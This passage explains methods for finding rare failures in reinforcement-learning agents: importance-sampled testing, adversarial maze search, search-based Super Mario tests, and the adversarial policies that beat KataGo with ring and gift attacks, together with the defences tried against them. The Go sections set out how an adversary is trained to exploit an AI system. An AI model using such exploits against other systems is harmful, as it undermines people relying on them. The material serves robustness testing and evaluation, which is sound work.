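An evaluator who tests only dangerous starts will see far more failures than the agent would have in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each episode a weight. Let d(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary testing and q(x) its probability in the guided test. With cᵢ = 1 if episode i contains a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n episodes is

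p̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = d(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

A start that the guided test draws fifty times too often gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate is right on average because the q's cancel. If f(x) is the true chance of failure from x, then

Σ q(x) · [d(x) / q(x)] · f(x) = Σ d(x) · f(x) = p

The estimate is unbiased for any q that gives nonzero probability to every start from which the agent can fail, so a bad predictor only makes it noisier.

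For a small example, say that 1% of starts are awkward and the agent fails from them 10% of the time. From the other 99% it fails once in 10,000 episodes. Its true failure probability is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

With 1,000 random episodes, the evaluator expects 1.1 failures and has a one-in-three chance of seeing none. If the evaluator instead draws half of the episodes from the awkward starts, each of those episodes gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary episode gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 500 awkward episodes produce about 50 failures, with a total weight of 50 × 0.02 = 1. Dividing by the 1,000 episodes gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0010.

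The missing 0.0001 comes from ordinary starts, where the method is weak. About 95% of the time, the 500 ordinary episodes contain no failure, and the estimate is slightly low. The rest of the time they contain at least one, each with a weight of 1.98, and the estimate jumps to about 0.003 or more. The estimates are exactly right on average, but if the predictor had classified a very dangerous group of starts as ordinary, most estimates would be much too low.

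The evaluator can do better than an even split. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to d(x) · √f(x). An awkward start is 1,000 times as risky as an ordinary one, so the evaluator should favor it by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. This puts 24% of the episodes on awkward starts, and the evaluator then needs about a sixth as many episodes as random testing for the same precision.

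Finding a first failure in this example is much easier than that. Random testing takes 910 episodes on average, while testing only the awkward starts takes ten, a gain of 91 times. The same gap appears in the experiments, where guided testing cut the episodes needed to find one failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 on the humanoid. The gains were smaller for estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. In driving, guided testing needed 750 episodes and random testing 11,000, a gain of 14 times. On the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000, a gain of 34 times. Estimation gains less because it has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

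The better estimates also helped in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so those 36 could not be ranked. The version chosen using the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor rule because reliability rose and fell late in training. Falls were so rare in training that the agent got very little practice at avoiding them.

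### What would carry over to Atari

The predictor picks starting conditions, and Atari offers few of them. No-op starts give about thirty, and playing each once takes less compute than training a predictor. With sticky actions, failures depend on which frames the emulator repeats an action on, and choosing a start does not control that.

An evaluator could in principle apply importance sampling to the repeats themselves. In the earlier example, a failure needs ten repeats in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes at a stickiness of 0.25. If the evaluator raises the stickiness to 0.9 for just those ten frames, the failure occurs in 35% of episodes. Each failure then gets a weight of (0.25/0.9)¹⁰, or 2.7 in a million, and multiplying that weight by 0.35 recovers the original rate of about one in a million. The evaluator could therefore run a few dozen episodes instead of several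 million.

But the evaluator has to know which ten frames matter. If the stickiness were instead raised throughout a five-minute episode, each weight would be a product of up to 18,000 ratios, and the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. A practical version would therefore need something like the risk predictor, but for moments in the middle of a game.

### Simple mazes and dangerous moments

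Searching over a wider set of situations can reveal unexpected failures. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (2018) studied agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. On average, the agents do as well as people. The researchers searched for wall layouts in which the agents did badly and found some where the agents never reached the goal.

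*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the search as derivative-free optimisation, meaning that it looks for mazes with a low average reward using only the measured rewards, without information about how a small change in a wall would affect the network. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high chance of failure. In many of the mazes the search found, the researchers could remove wall after wall and the agent would still fail, leaving some very simple mazes that it could not solve.

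The agents still failed when most of the walls were removed, so the search had not just found very hard mazes. Other agents, including some with quite different network designs, failed in the same mazes, so the failures were not an accident of one training run. They probably come from something the agents had in common, and the range of mazes they trained on is an obvious candidate. However, the maze generator may seldom produce mazes with so few walls, so these results show a weakness but not how often it matters.

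Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, ran a search on a video game, Nintendo's Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a level full of enemies and pits. The agents were versions of Double DQN. The test begins without them:

1. A search program plays the level by trial and error. Whenever Mario dies, it backs up to an earlier state and tries another action, until it finds one complete route to the end.
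2. The states on that route where it had to back up are the "boundary states". Mario can still survive from there, but at least one available action leads to certain death.
3. The tester replays the route up to a boundary state, or to a point just before or after it, and hands control to the agent for 40 steps.
4. The test fails if Mario dies. The tester repeats each test ten times, because the game and the agent may both behave randomly.

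Death is avoidable from every one of these states, which is not true of some human starts. The search program survived from all of them using only two actions, both of which every agent also had.

Every agent failed some of the tests. One that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10% of the tests that began exactly at a boundary state. An agent with the largest set of actions failed 38%. It did best at the boundary states early in the level, which it had practised most. At the third and fourth boundary states, it passed the tests that began exactly there but sometimes failed from a few steps away. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster.

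The tester places the agent in dangerous spots that its own route might avoid, and counts each spot equally, however often the agent would get there. A failure rate of 38% therefore does not mean that Mario dies in 38% of ordinary games. The tests are good at showing where an agent is weak, but to get a failure probability, an evaluator would have to weight each result by how often the agent reaches that situation.

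Tappler and colleagues also compared how often each agent failed with its average reward. Across all the agents, at four stages of training, the correlation was −0.7. That is about as strong as the link Giacobbe and colleagues found between reward and safety in Atari, but it may overstate how well reward indicates safety. These agents lose a large amount of reward when they lose a life, so the two measures partly overlap, and longer training tends to improve both. Among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest earned the least reward.

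The search is harder when the game is random, because an action can have several outcomes and a single try shows only one. By the same arithmetic as for clean records, the program needs 22 tries of an action for a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that happens 10% of the time. With sticky actions and a frame skip of four, the emulator drops a changed action entirely once in 256 times, so the program would need 589 tries of every action in every state for the same chance of seeing this. Searching for the route in a deterministic emulator and turning on sticky actions only when the agent takes over would take much less computation.

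### An opponent who looks for the worst case

In a two-player game, the opponent can search for the agent's failures. The relevant traces are all the games an opponent could bring about with legal moves, and the agent's worst case is its result against the opponent that exploits it best.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches, and with a few thousand visits it is far stronger than any human.

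The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, for the single purpose of beating KataGo:

- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves, since copying KataGo's would have produced just another good Go player.
- In its own look-ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect the weights.
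- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. A simple rule against early passing fixed this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. So the researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring.

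| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but too slowly to be a practical defence. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, sometimes until one move before. Its estimates gave no warning, as with the Amidar agent that overestimated its reward in unfamiliar states.

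The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, so the search took considerable computation. But the strategy it found is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

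### Why self-play left the weakness

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should help remove weaknesses because each side has to learn to counter any trick the other finds. In idealised versions of self-play, the players provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and any real training run covers only a tiny fraction of them.

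Self-play removes the weaknesses that come up in its games. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side has a reason to spend dozens of moves preparing to capture it. The games that would correct the mistake then hardly ever happen, however long training goes on.

This is the most likely explanation, though nobody has proved it. Another possibility, suggested by KataGo's developer, is that convolutional networks, the kind KataGo uses, misjudge large rings because they assess whether a group of stones is safe by passing information between neighbouring points. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary beat that program with rings too. This points to self-play, since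 the other Go programs with this weakness probably also trained that way, but all these networks may share some other fault.

OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, also learned mostly from self-play. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for several days. By OpenAI's count, it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, and the 42 losses were to 29 different teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. Repeat wins alone don't show that anyone had found a trick like the one in Go, because teams could play many games and some were much better than others. These differences in skill also mean that the 99.4% win rate depends on which teams chose to play.

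### Three attempts to defend a Go program

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and in each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon defended well against the original adversary.

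Over nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the current adversary.

**A different network.** This was the program with the vision transformer.

| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
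| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. The mistake is especially odd because one of the network's inputs marks these illegal moves.

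The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the new adversary trained against the nine-round program won only 4%. However, that new adversary had used less than 5% as much computation as the program it was attacking. The last adversary of the series used 26% and still won often at sixteen times as many visits.

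Defending against any fixed adversary took little compute and worked almost perfectly. The program produced by the nine rounds beat all eight earlier adversaries, but it seems to have learned a collection of particular rings. The new attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, since the same precaution works against all the attacks. Similarly, the humanoid agent learned to stand up from the poses it had once fallen from but still fell from others.

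Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole weakness, but producing attacks takes a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while people play against it. Continued learning would change the contest because the defender was frozen in all of these experiments, so the same trick could work repeatedly. A person who lost a ring once would be on guard in the next game.

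### Is a failure found by search too rare to matter?

A search with enough traces to choose from can always find a failure, such as a Breakout game in which sticky actions prevent the agent from ever serving the ball. Fixing such failures would waste effort and could make ordinary play worse. Even one fall in 110,000 episodes matters little on a leaderboard. At five minutes an episode, an Atari agent that failed that rarely would play for more than a year between failures.

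The objection is sound against any search that reports a failure without its probability. It is much weaker against Uesato and colleagues' method, which considers only starts that ordinary testing could also produce and can estimate how likely a failure is. An evaluator can then multiply that probability by the number of episodes and the harm each failure does. A rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes is negligible for a single demonstration, but a million robots that each run one episode a day would fall about nine times a day. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car maker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving, so a crash rate of one in 100 million miles determines whether the car should be on the road at all.

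When an agent faces an opponent, its probability of failure isn't fixed, because it depends on what the opponent knows. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring weakness before them. An estimate based on all those games would have put the probability of failure close to zero, which would have been correct for those players but far too low for anyone who had read about the trick. So the objection fails whenever someone can learn how to cause the failure and gains from doing so.

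Single-player Atari games have no such opponent, so the case for search depends more on what a failure reveals about the agent. If the agent still fails in a maze after most of the walls are removed, that points to a general fault, which probably causes failures in many untested mazes. A failure that disappears when one frame changes is more likely to be an isolated accident. Once a search has found a failure, testing similar cases takes little extra work and is a reasonable way to decide which failures deserve attention.

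### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers seemed robust against weak attacks but misclassified nearly every image under stronger ones. In 2023, KataGo won nearly all its games against the original adversary but lost most of its games against a retrained version of that adversary.

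Guided testing can give less assurance than random testing for the same number of episodes. If the evaluator who splits 1,000 episodes evenly between awkward and ordinary starts sees no failures, the failure rate from ordinary starts, which are 99% of all starts, could still be as high as 0.6%. If all 1,000 episodes had used random starts and none had failed, the limit would have been 0.3%. The guided test is better only if the predictor is right about where failures are more likely.

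Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that no input in a given set can cause a violation. Kohli and colleagues describe methods that do this for image classifiers by bounding the network's possible outputs, but these methods are hard to scale to large networks. A game adds thousands of decisions in a row, each depending on the ones before.

For agents that are too complicated to verify, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side. If the random test finds several failures, the evaluator uses its estimate. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the estimate from the guided test. At worst, this takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.
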